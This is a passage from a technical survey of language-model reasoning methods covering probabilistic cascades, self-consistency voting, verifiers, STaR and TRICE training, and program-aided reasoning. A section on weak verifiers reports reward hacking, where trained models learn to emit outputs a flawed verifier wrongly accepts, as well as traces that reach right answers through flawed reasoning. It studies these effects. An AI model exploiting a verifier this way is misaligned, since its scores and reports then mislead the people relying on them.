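    answer = sample("answer", question, trace)
    return answer
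```

The other techniques change where the probabilities come from or add variables:

- Chain of thought: p(T | Q, D) · p(A | Q, T, D), where D is the set of exemplars in the prompt.
- Scratchpad: the same product without D, using a model whose weights have changed through fine-tuning on worked solutions.
- Selection-inference: p(sₜ | Cₜ, Q) · p(iₜ | sₜ) in each round, where Cₜ is the facts available, sₜ the selection and iₜ the conclusion.
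- Verifier: an extra factor p(V = 1 | Q, T, A), where V = 1 means that the verifier accepts the solution.
- Tool use: R = tool(T), followed by p(A | Q, T, R). A calculator always returns the same result for the same input, so this step adds no randomness.

With a verifier, the program observes V = 1, just as the coin program observed Y. The result is

p(T, A | Q, V = 1) ∝ p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T) · p(V = 1 | Q, T, A),

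where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a verifier accepts each of the two correct mask traces 90% of the time and the faulty one 30% of the time. The answer 63 then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and 138 has 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. After rescaling, the probability of 63 rises from 60% to about 82%. The simplest way to get this result is rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and throws away every run that the verifier rejects.

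### Why a fixed graph is not enough

Creswell and colleagues ran selection-inference for a set number of rounds, so one could draw all of its variables in advance. In Dohan and colleagues' version, another call decides after each round whether to stop:

```
def selection_inference(question, facts):
    conclusions = []
    for round in 1 to 5:
        chosen = sample("selection", question, facts + conclusions)
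        new    = sample("inference", chosen)
        add new to conclusions
        if sample("stop", question, conclusions) == "yes":
            leave the loop
    return sample("answer", question, conclusions)
```

The number of variables now depends on what the model writes. A graph could still include five rounds and mark some as unused, but this doesn't work for recursion. Suppose a program answers a question directly with probability 1 − p and otherwise splits it into two, handling each part the same way. For p below one half, it handles 1/(1 − 2p) questions on average, or five when p is 0.4. A single run may need far more, so no finite graph covers every case. When p is 0.6, the program has a one in three chance of never finishing.

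A probabilistic program can describe all of this because it is code. *Automated learning with a probabilistic programming language* (2018) suggests the name "programmatic model" for a model written as a program, by analogy with "graphical model".

Fixed graphs are still useful for simpler purposes. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes one that helps identify which steps in an actuarial workflow contribute most to the overall uncertainty. The graph covers an abstracted run of the workflow and omits the full control logic.

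A drawback of the "stop" call above is that it leaves a control-flow decision to chance. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this is a mistake in systems where a model chooses each next step, and that looping, branching and stopping belong in ordinary code.

### The twenty questions experiment

Dohan and colleagues demonstrated their framework on a version of Twenty Questions limited to ten questions. The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model played both Alice, who knows a concept, and Bob, who has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The program started each of Bob's questions with "Is the concept" and let the model finish it. If Alice's reply contained the secret word, the program replaced that word with "concept". A run ended when Bob named the concept, failed to produce a question, or had asked all ten questions.

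They sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts and reported that the model solved 29% of the tasks. Their appendix lists 11 solved concepts (27.5%), including "apple", "shoes" and "beauty". They don't say how many of a concept's 50 conversations had to succeed. The test for success was also generous, since Bob only had to mention the word. In one conversation that counted as a success, Bob asked whether the concept was abstract "such as love or happiness", and the concept was love. In a failed conversation about television, Alice agreed that the concept was a game, and Bob then asked twice whether it came from the Monopoly board.

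Dohan and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of the framework that they did not try, which is to condition on Alice saying yes as early as possible and then infer which questions Bob should ask. They instead sampled conversations from start to finish and rejected the malformed ones, and they acknowledged that they had evaluated no inference method beyond rejection sampling. The experiment is evidence that a cascade with a loop and two roles can run, but it leaves open whether treating the cascade as a probability distribution makes it work any better.

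### Compositions as software

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) also joins model calls together, but it doesn't treat the result as a distribution. Its aim is to let people see and change what happens between calls. The paper surveys 73 existing uses of language models and identifies eight basic operations, such as classifying an input, splitting a text into points and listing ideas. Its main example turns blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review. One step extracts the problems, the next suggests improvements for each, and the last combines everything into a paragraph. The user can edit any intermediate text or rearrange the steps.

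Twenty people tried both this interface and an ordinary text box, each running on LaMDA. They got better results with the chain about 82% of the time, and rated it more transparent and easier to control. The researchers had designed the chains for both tasks beforehand, so the study mainly tested how well people worked with a good decomposition, not whether they could invent one. The interface treated randomness only as a setting for each step, with a temperature of 0.7 for listing ideas and 0 for classification.

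*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a language in which a prompt is a script with gaps for the model to fill. The script can contain loops and conditions, and a separate clause sets constraints, such as a three-word limit on an answer. The system blocks tokens that would certainly break a constraint, which avoids generating text only to discard it. In the paper's tests, this and other optimizations cut costs by 26–85%.

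LMQL has some probabilistic features. It can search for jointly likely values for the gaps in a prompt, and it can report the model's probabilities for a list of possible values of the last gap. But blocking tokens that would violate a constraint is different from conditioning on the constraint. Suppose a model starts its text with "a" 90% of the time and with "b" 10% of the time. Only 1% of the continuations of "a" satisfy the constraint, while all continuations of "b" do. If the system blocks bad tokens as it generates text, 90% of outputs will still start with "a". Conditioning on the constraint gives "a" a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "b" a weight of 0.1, so only about 8% of outputs should start with "a".

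*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) tre ​ats a composition of model calls as software to optimise. The programmer declares each call's inputs and outputs, as in "question -> answer", and joins the calls in Python. A compiler runs the program on training questions, keeps the traces of runs that score well on a chosen measure, and uses them as exemplars. In cascade terms, this draws traces from p(T | Q, A is right), although DSPy only uses them to find better prompts.

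On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 25.2% with a one-step program and 61.7% after two rounds of compiling. A chain-of-thought program scored 72.4% with reasoning written by people and 72.9% with exemplars the compiler found. The one-step program's gain came partly from what was in effect chain-of-thought prompting. Khattab and colleagues found in the compiled prompts that the model could reason in the space meant for the answer, because scoring used only the final number.

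| System | What the user supplies | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chains | Steps, and edits along the way | Runs each step and shows the result |
| LMQL | A script with gaps and constraints | Fills the gaps with likely text that fits |
| DSPy | A program, examples and a measure of success | Looks for prompts that raise the score |
| Cascades | A program and any observed values | Defines a distribution to sample from or condition |

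DSPy has done best in practice. As of late 2026, its website reports more than 7.5 million downloads a month and lists Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox among its users. Development of LMQL seems to have stopped. In May 2025, the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms showed that LMQL's code had last changed in June 2024.

### Programs that return a distribution

Work on the probabilistic approach continued on a smaller scale. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) describes a library with commands for sampling and conditioning the text of a single model. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), a second model writes the programs that use this library.

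The closest successor to cascades is a language called PPDL, which Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, call the first probabilistic language for programs that combine several model and tool calls. They don't cite Dohan and colleagues, who had released an implementation of cascades four years earlier. A PPDL program samples by calling a model, and a command called `factor` raises or lowers the score of the current run. The system runs the program N times and returns a distribution over the outputs. If run i returns vᵢ with a total score of gᵢ, the probability of output v is

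P(v) = Σ_{i: vᵢ = v} exp(gᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(gᵢ).

In one example, a model writes a function for the nth centred hexagonal number, first producing a plan and then the code. One `factor` command scores the plan by how confidently the same model judges it correct, and another scores the code by the warnings from an automatic checker. Three of five runs produced the same wrong formula, so a majority vote would have chosen it. One run found the right formula, 1 + 3n(n − 1), and received a probability of 99.988%.

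The user can switch between voting, weighting by score and other methods without changing the program. The results varied:

| Task and model | One run | Most common of five | Five runs weighted by score | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Granite 4 small | 83.8% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama 4 Maverick | 95.3% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| MBPP, Granite 4 small | 69.7% | 69.7% | 80.5% | 92.0% |
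| LiveCodeBench (harder programming), gpt-oss-20b | 20.8% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 40.2% |

The strongest evidence for the approach is a test on 244 mathematical proof problems, where a proof checker counted the errors in each attempt. With the same token budget, a single run that kept repairing its proof solved an average of 73 problems, forty independent runs solved 88, and forty runs in which the system repeatedly replaced poor attempts with copies of better ones solved 95. The scores in this test came from a reliable proof checker, but on the other tasks they came partly or wholly from the model's evaluation of its own work. Mandel and colleagues warn that steering by scores can only be as good as the information in them.

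Researchers have also searched for good cascades instead of writing them by hand, an idea that Dohan and colleagues left for later. *BayesFlow* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a starting distribution over possible workflows, then uses feedback to sample better ones.

### What the framework adds and what it costs

The clearest benefit of treating model calls as probabilistic programs is a common language for describing what each call can read, which variables are random and what the program has observed. A probabilistic program can also carry several possibilities forward and weigh them against later evidence. An ordinary pipeline passes on one string with no record of how uncertain it was, and Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, warn that early errors can build up across the parts of a system in ways that are hard to detect.

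Statisticians have also developed many inference methods for such programs, and some work well for language models. Garg and colleagues asked for a function that adds the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, and the model wrote `0 + 2`. Their method treats the 0 as a random variable and can replace it with a 2, drawn from the probabilities the model had already computed for that position, without another call. Such substitutions raised accuracy by up to 7% on three benchmarks. The method assumes that the later tokens don't depend on the replaced one, which is often false in ordinary text.

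The main drawback is that inference over strings is hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so any practical method has to work from a tiny sample. Rejection sampling also takes a lot of compute when the observed event is rare. If a verifier accepts one run in a thousand, the program needs a thousand runs on average for each one it keeps.

Comparing answers as strings also misses agreement. "63" and "sixty-three" count as different values, as do two correct programs with different variable names. Dohan and colleagues note that counting identical answers is practical because most benchmarks have answers of only a couple of words. Missed agreement between correct programs may help explain the poor LiveCodeBench results above. In Mandel and colleagues' example program, a run that yields no usable code returns an empty string. If the benchmark program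 does the same, these failed runs all match each other, while correct solutions seldom do.

p(A | Q) is the probability that a program will output a given answer, and it changes with the wording of the prompt and the temperature. The formula doesn't guarantee that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The 99.988% for the hexagonal formula likewise reflects five runs and the scores they happened to receive, so it isn't the probability that the code is correct.

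Chain-of-thought prompting shows that a model's output probabilities are not a consistent set of beliefs. PaLM solved about three times as many GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning as when it answered directly. If both methods reflected the same beliefs, summing an answer's probability over all possible reasoning traces would give its probability under direct prompting. The difference is consistent with probability theory, because the two prompts define distributions over different texts. But anyone who wants to treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs has to choose which prompt to use.

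Models can now do much better when explicitly asked to update probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models violated Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, they were almost exactly right and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence, and running code let them handle problems that have no simple formula. Those tests compared the models' answers with known correct ones. Open-ended questions usually have no known answer, so anyone using a cascade for them has to measure calibration separately on questions that do.

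## Voting, checking and learning from sampled reasoning

A program that can't sum over every possible reasoning trace can sample some and count how often each answer appears. It can also have a verifier score each trace, and developers can train the model on traces that ended in the right answer.

### Voting on answers

Suppose a model given the masks problem now writes one of four traces:

| Trace | Probability | Answer |
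|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the first week: 288 − 150 | 0.35 | 138 |
| Subtracts 75, then 150 | 0.25 | 63 |
| Adds 75 and 150, then subtracts 225 | 0.20 | 63 |
| Leaves out the second week: 288 − 75 | 0.20 | 213 |

The most likely trace ends in 138, but the two traces that end in 63 have a combined probability of 0.45. A program that samples traces and returns the most common answer will return 63 about 45% of the time with one sample, 52% with five, 75% with 40, and almost always with 1,000.

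The answer 63 wins with less than half the probability because the wrong traces give different answers. If both mistakes had led to 138, that answer would have probability 0.55, and more samples would make the vote more likely to be wrong. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the success of a vote depends on how the wrong answers split, which doesn't matter if one only asks whether any sample is right.

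Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reused Wei and colleagues' exemplars, sampled 40 outputs per question and took the most common final answer. For comparison, they also ran each model once per question, always taking the most likely next token.

| Model | Test | One trace | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
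| UL2, 20 billion weights | GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | GSM8K | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Codex | GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | StrategyQA | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | Last letters, four words | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. On the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected, UL2 scored 19.7% with one random sample, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. One random sample did worse than always taking the most likely token, which scored 23.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples.

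Weighting each trace's vote by its probability counts that probability twice, because sampling already produces likely traces more often. For the masks, 138 would get 0.35² ≈ 0.12 and 63 would get 0.25² + 0.20² ≈ 0.10, so the wrong answer, 138, would win. On GSM8K, this weighting lowered PaLM's score from 74.4% with a plain vote to 59.9%. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length, the weights came out nearly equal and the score was 74.1%.

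Voting suits tasks where a program can check whether two answers match, which rules out most essays and plans. A program can also hold a vote after each step of a long task instead of once at the end.

### Scoring traces with a verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts the four traces, in the order of the table, with probabilities 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Conditioning on acceptance gives:

| Answer | Before | Weight after checking | Probability after checking |
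|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 63 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.51 ≈ 0.71 |
| 213 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.16 |

A verifier can also select a right answer that is too rare to win a vote. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the model generated 10,000 samples for each mathematics problem, and on many problems some samples were right but too few to win.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on GSM8K in three steps:

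1. They fine-tuned a model to write solutions, stopping after two passes through the training problems because its solutions became too alike after that.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model to predict, after every token, whether the solution would turn out right.

At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier's scores were used to pick the best one. With this method, a model with 6 billion weights did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once. The verifier helped only when it had many training problems. Adding a vote improved results further, and with 100 solutions it worked best to vote among the three to five with the highest scores.

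A large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this to suggest that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

### Learning from traces that end well

Voting and checking leave the model unchanged, so every new question costs many samples. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the samples as training data. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten worked solutions, and it repeats five steps:

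1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every training question, with the worked solutions in its prompt.
2. A program keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt marks the correct answer, and the model writes a trace that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalisation.
4. The program keeps those traces too, if they end in the right answer, and removes the hint from the question.
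5. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, and the new model starts again at step 1.

If the model answered 138 to the masks problem, for example, step 3 would give it the correct answer, 63, and it might then write 288 − 75 − 150 = 63. Without this step, the model gets no training on questions it can't already answer.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, with 6 billion weights:

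| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The best CommonsenseQA score nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 30 times as large. Rationalisation barely helped on GSM8K, where it added only 0.5% of the training problems. It helped much more in the early stages of learning addition, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% in one round.

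### Traces as hidden variables

Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as a rough form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some variables are missing from the data. Here the data contain questions and answers, and the missing variable is the trace. The expectation step works out which traces are likely, given the question and its right answer. It alternates with the maximisation step, which adjusts the model to make those traces more probable.

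For the masks, knowing that the answer is 63 rules out the first and last traces. The other two had probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20, which become 0.25/0.45 ≈ 56% and 0.20/0.45 ≈ 44%. The maximisation step then trains the model on both in that proportion.

STaR instead always takes the most likely token. If that led it to the 138 trace, it would discard the trace and need the hint, even though sampling would produce a correct trace 45% of the time.

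Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, stayed closer to the statistics. For each question they maximised the logarithm of the summed probability,

log p(A | Q) = log Σ_T p(T | Q) · c(T, A),

where c(T, A) is 1 if trace T ends in the right answer A and 0 otherwise. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model, is

∇ log p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q, A) · ∇ log p(T | Q).

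So training needs samples from p(T | Q, A), the distribution over traces that reach the known answer. The logarithm keeps hard questions from being downweighted. STaR approximately maximises p(A | Q) itself, whose gradient is the one above multiplied by p(A | Q). A question the model solves 90% of the time therefore gets a weight of 0.9, while one it solves 1% of the time gets 0.01, and training may fail to improve the model on it.

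TRICE stores one reasoning trace for each question, initially generated from a prompt that may include the answer. In each round, the model writes a new trace without seeing the answer. If the new trace reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one; otherwise the old one stays. The model then trains on the stored trace if its answer is right. A fuller version also trains the model to make wrong traces less likely.

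Phan and colleagues tested this on a medium-sized PaLM 2 model. They left its weights alone and trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. These are the GSM8K results:

| Training data | One trace | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 19.4% | not applicable |
| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| Solutions written by people | 58.6% | 73.8% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9% | 87.0% |

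Rejection sampling means drawing four new traces per question each time and training on the correct ones. This simpler method did best on GSM8K, but over 27 other reasoning tasks it averaged 64.6%, compared with 72.8% for TRICE and 62.0% for STaR. The model's own traces were also better training data than human solutions. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on human text may teach the model more about imitating its style than about the reasoning.

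Later work varied the expectation step. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample likely traces directly, given both the question and the answer. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats the thoughts behind ordinary text as the hidden variable, and each improved model generates better thoughts for the next round of training.

### When samples share a mistake

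Voting fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer, which makes it less accurate than a single sample.

On hard questions, voting often makes a right answer less likely than taking a single sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

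Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was higher when more samples agreed, and proposed using agreement as a measure of confidence. On GPQA Diamond, agreement was a poor measure. Among the questions with the most agreement, the more accurate model's vote was right only 52.5% of the time, and the other model's was right 28.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the loss with a formula for the effective number of votes,

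N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of samples and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of samples is worth more than 3.3. The samples for any one question are independent draws, but across a whole test their errors are correlated because some questions mislead most of the draws. The obvious remedy is to give each sample a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. That didn't help.

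Stronger models have the same problem. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports 78.5% accuracy on a set of video questions for a single ordinary call to Gemini and 77.4% for a vote among three calls, because two or more of the three answers often rest on the same misreading of the scene.

Models trained to reason at length make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights stayed the same. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on, and it rose in all nine other comparisons. But reasoning cut the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from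 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five tests, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

Choosing better among the samples can only help if one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases. Eight more samples from the same model rarely changed the outcome. Having the model write and run eight programs worked better. Replacing the vote's answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one corrected 2.6 votes per hundred and made no correct answer wrong.

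### What a weak verifier lets through

If a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a trace of the masks problem, it returns 63 with probability 0.71, however many traces it has to sample. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit on accuracy in programming tasks. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on the code that passed. Code from weaker models failed the larger set more often, so some of these models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the harm from shipping a faulty program was taken into account, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero.

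Sampling more solutions for a verifier to score can also make results worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Verifier errors are more dangerous when a model trains against the verifier, because the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language models accept a response consisting of a single colon.

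Random verifier errors do surprisingly little harm to training. If a verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, right answers earn 1 − f − r more reward on average than wrong ones. As long as this difference is positive, training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model reached 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

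Verifier errors do far more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. When researchers made a verifier accept any response containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. In another study, the verifier's error arose naturally, and 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

Models don't always learn to exploit gaps in a verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that earned a reward by passing incomplete tests but failed stricter ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, while many of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty strict test. Training with the incomplete tests gave more reward, but the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit them. The tests mostly rewarded mistakes it was already making.

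### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR, TRICE and Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers all judge a trace by its final answer. Zelikman and colleagues give examples of traces that pass this filter despite flawed reasoning. Asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, "Therefore, the answer is tree". Asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it gave reasons for the airport but answered train station, which was the answer in the hint.

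Phan and colleagues saw the same thing in a method they tried and dropped. A model given the right answer learned to write its usual reasoning, mistakes included, and add the right answer at the end.

Flawed traces pass the filter more often when the right answer is easy to reach by accident. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound, and the sound ones reach the right answer 90% of the time. If the flawed ones reach it 20% of the time, as they might by guessing among five options, 82% of the traces that pass the filter are sound. If the flawed ones reach it only 2% of the time, as they might on a problem with a numerical answer, 98% are sound. In both cases the filter raises the share of sound traces, which may be why training on final answers works as well as it does.

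When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from bad reasoning. On addition, the scratchpads became nonsense and the model stopped improving. Phan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and also got right answers through wrong reasoning, but their model, which was stronger to begin with, still improved on most tasks. They didn't measure the quality of its reasoning.

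Newer systems can still reach right answers through bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a physics question with a picture of magnets in which two south poles face each other. The model wrote that the poles attract, which is false, but chose the right option. Feedback on each step would penalise this reasoning, while a reward for the final answer reinforces it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) states the more hopeful view in its title. To judge the reasoning itself, it had a language model check each trace three times. If one check wrongly passes a flawed trace 20% of the time and the checks are independent, all three will pass it only 0.8% of the time. But checks by one model are likely to share mistakes, as sampled answers do. Gupta and Joshi report that even when nine different leading models acted as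 judges, their errors overlapped so much that their votes were worth only about two independent ones.

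## Handing steps to code and external tools

A model can plan every step of a calculation correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. One remedy is to have the model write the steps as a program and have an interpreter, the software that runs code, do the arithmetic. In Sprague and colleagues' terms, the model plans and the interpreter executes.

For the clinic's masks, the model might write this in Python:

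```
ordered     = 12 * 24
first_week  = 75
second_week = 2 * first_week
remaining   = ordered - first_week - second_week
print(remaining)
```

The interpreter then works through the lines in order:

| Line | Calculation | Value stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 24 | `ordered` = 288 |
| 2 | none | `first_week` = 75 |
| 3 | 2 × 75 | `second_week` = 150 |
| 4 | 288 − 75 − 150 | `remaining` = 63 |
| 5 | none | prints 63 |

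The model never writes 288, 150 or 63. If T is the program and run(T) is what it prints, the probability of an answer is the total probability of the programs that print it:

p(A | Q) = Σ_{T: run(T) = A} p(T | Q).

Running the program, like using a calculator, adds no randomness.

### Programs as reasoning traces

Two groups published this idea in November 2022. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) rewrote existing chain-of-thought exemplars as Python, leaving out the final answers because the interpreter would supply them. Codex wrote a whole program for each question, and the interpreter then ran it once.

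Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) also used Codex in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, with four to eight exemplars per test. The model's programs could call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations, so the model only had to write an equation down. The researchers tested the method on school mathematics and on questions about financial tables and text.

| Test | Run by | Chain of thought | Program |
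|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gao and colleagues | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | Chen and colleagues | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| Ling and colleagues' algebra problems | Chen and colleagues | 45.3% | 54.1% |
| FinQA (finance) | Chen and colleagues | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| Working out dates | Gao and colleagues | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Counting objects in a list | Gao and colleagues | 73.0% | 96.7% |

Chen and colleagues sorted the algebra problems by type. Programs helped most with equations, combinatorics and calculations that repeat a step many times, and made little difference to plain arithmetic, geometry and probability. A two-line loop can do 50 additions, while a model using chain of thought has to write out all 50. If the model got each addition right 90% of the time, it would get all 50 right less than 1% of the time.

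Most of the gain from having a model write code depends on running the code, rather than on writing it making the model reason better. When Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then state the result itself, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems, barely more than the 19.7% it solved with direct prompting and far less than with an ordinary chain of thought.

The way the programs are written also affects the score. Rewriting the exemplars' programs as one-line expressions lowered it to 47.8%, and replacing variable names like `money_left` with single letters lowered it to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained the letters brought it back to 69.0%. An interpreter ignores both comments and the meaning of names, so they can only have helped the model write the right program. The model also has to be good at code. An early version of GPT-3 scored 26.5% with a chain of thought and 8.6% with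 programs.

A calculator is a simpler alternative to running code, but it helps less. When Chen and colleagues used one to correct the equations in Codex's chains of thought, the model's GSM8K score rose by only about two points. They attribute the small gain to the rigid software that extracts equations from the text, which misses many of them.

Stronger models still gained. GPT-4 went from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

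### Arithmetic errors and reasoning errors

About half the numbers in GSM8K are between 0 and 8, so a model that does its own arithmetic scores better than it would with larger numbers. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-HARD, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

| Method (Codex) | GSM8K | GSM-HARD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.7% | 5.0% |
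| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Large numbers might cause errors by making the multiplication harder or by confusing the model about what to multiply. A comparison of 25 pairs of chains of thought, each pair answering the same question with small and large numbers, found nearly identical wording in 16 pairs. For a bag marked $140 with a 5% discount, the model wrote that the customer pays 95% of the price and correctly gave $133. With a price of $3,921,772.07, it wrote the same reasoning but gave an answer almost $5,000 too high. Putting large numbers in the prompt's examples hardly helped.

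Programs also lost about 11 points, even though Python doesn't get worse at arithmetic as numbers grow. Some of the altered questions make no sense, which may lead a model to write a different program. One describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. The test also favours programs, because most of its reference answers came from rerunning PAL programs that had solved the original questions, with the number changed. The researchers checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no mistakes.

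The finance questions are better evidence because their large numbers come from real documents. They also show that voting is a poor substitute for an interpreter. On FinQA, a vote over 40 chains of thought scored 44.4%, four points more than a single chain and 20 points less than a single program. On GSM8K, where the numbers are small and arithmetic errors vary more from chain to chain, voting removed most of the difference between the two methods, with chains of thought scoring 78.0% and programs 80.4%.

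Once an interpreter does the arithmetic, the remaining errors are in reading and planning. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another set of finance questions. In 47%, the model gave a variable the wrong value, for example by taking the wrong figure from a table. In 33%, it used the right values but set up the calculation wrongly, and 15% had both problems. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all.

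### Translating a question for a solver

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) ran the steps for a different reason. They wanted the reasoning trace to produce the answer, which an ordinary chain of thought may not do. In one of their examples, a model worked out how much money a boy made by selling Lego sets and how much he spent on video games, then answered that he had 0 sets left, even though the number 0 appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

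Their method has two stages. In the translation stage, a model turns the question into a program with comments. In the second stage, a solver computes the answer from the program alone. The solver depends on the task:

- Python for word problems.
- Datalog, a language for logical queries, for some questions about general knowledge.
- A planning program for a kitchen robot's tasks.
- A set of rules for questions about family relationships, such as that a daughter's son is a grandson.

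The comments list subquestions, much as least-to-most prompting does. Each subquestion has a note of the earlier answers it depends on and the words in the problem that support it. For the third line of the mask program, the comment would contain the subquestion of how many masks the clinic used in the second week, a reference to the first week, and the quote "twice as many in the second".

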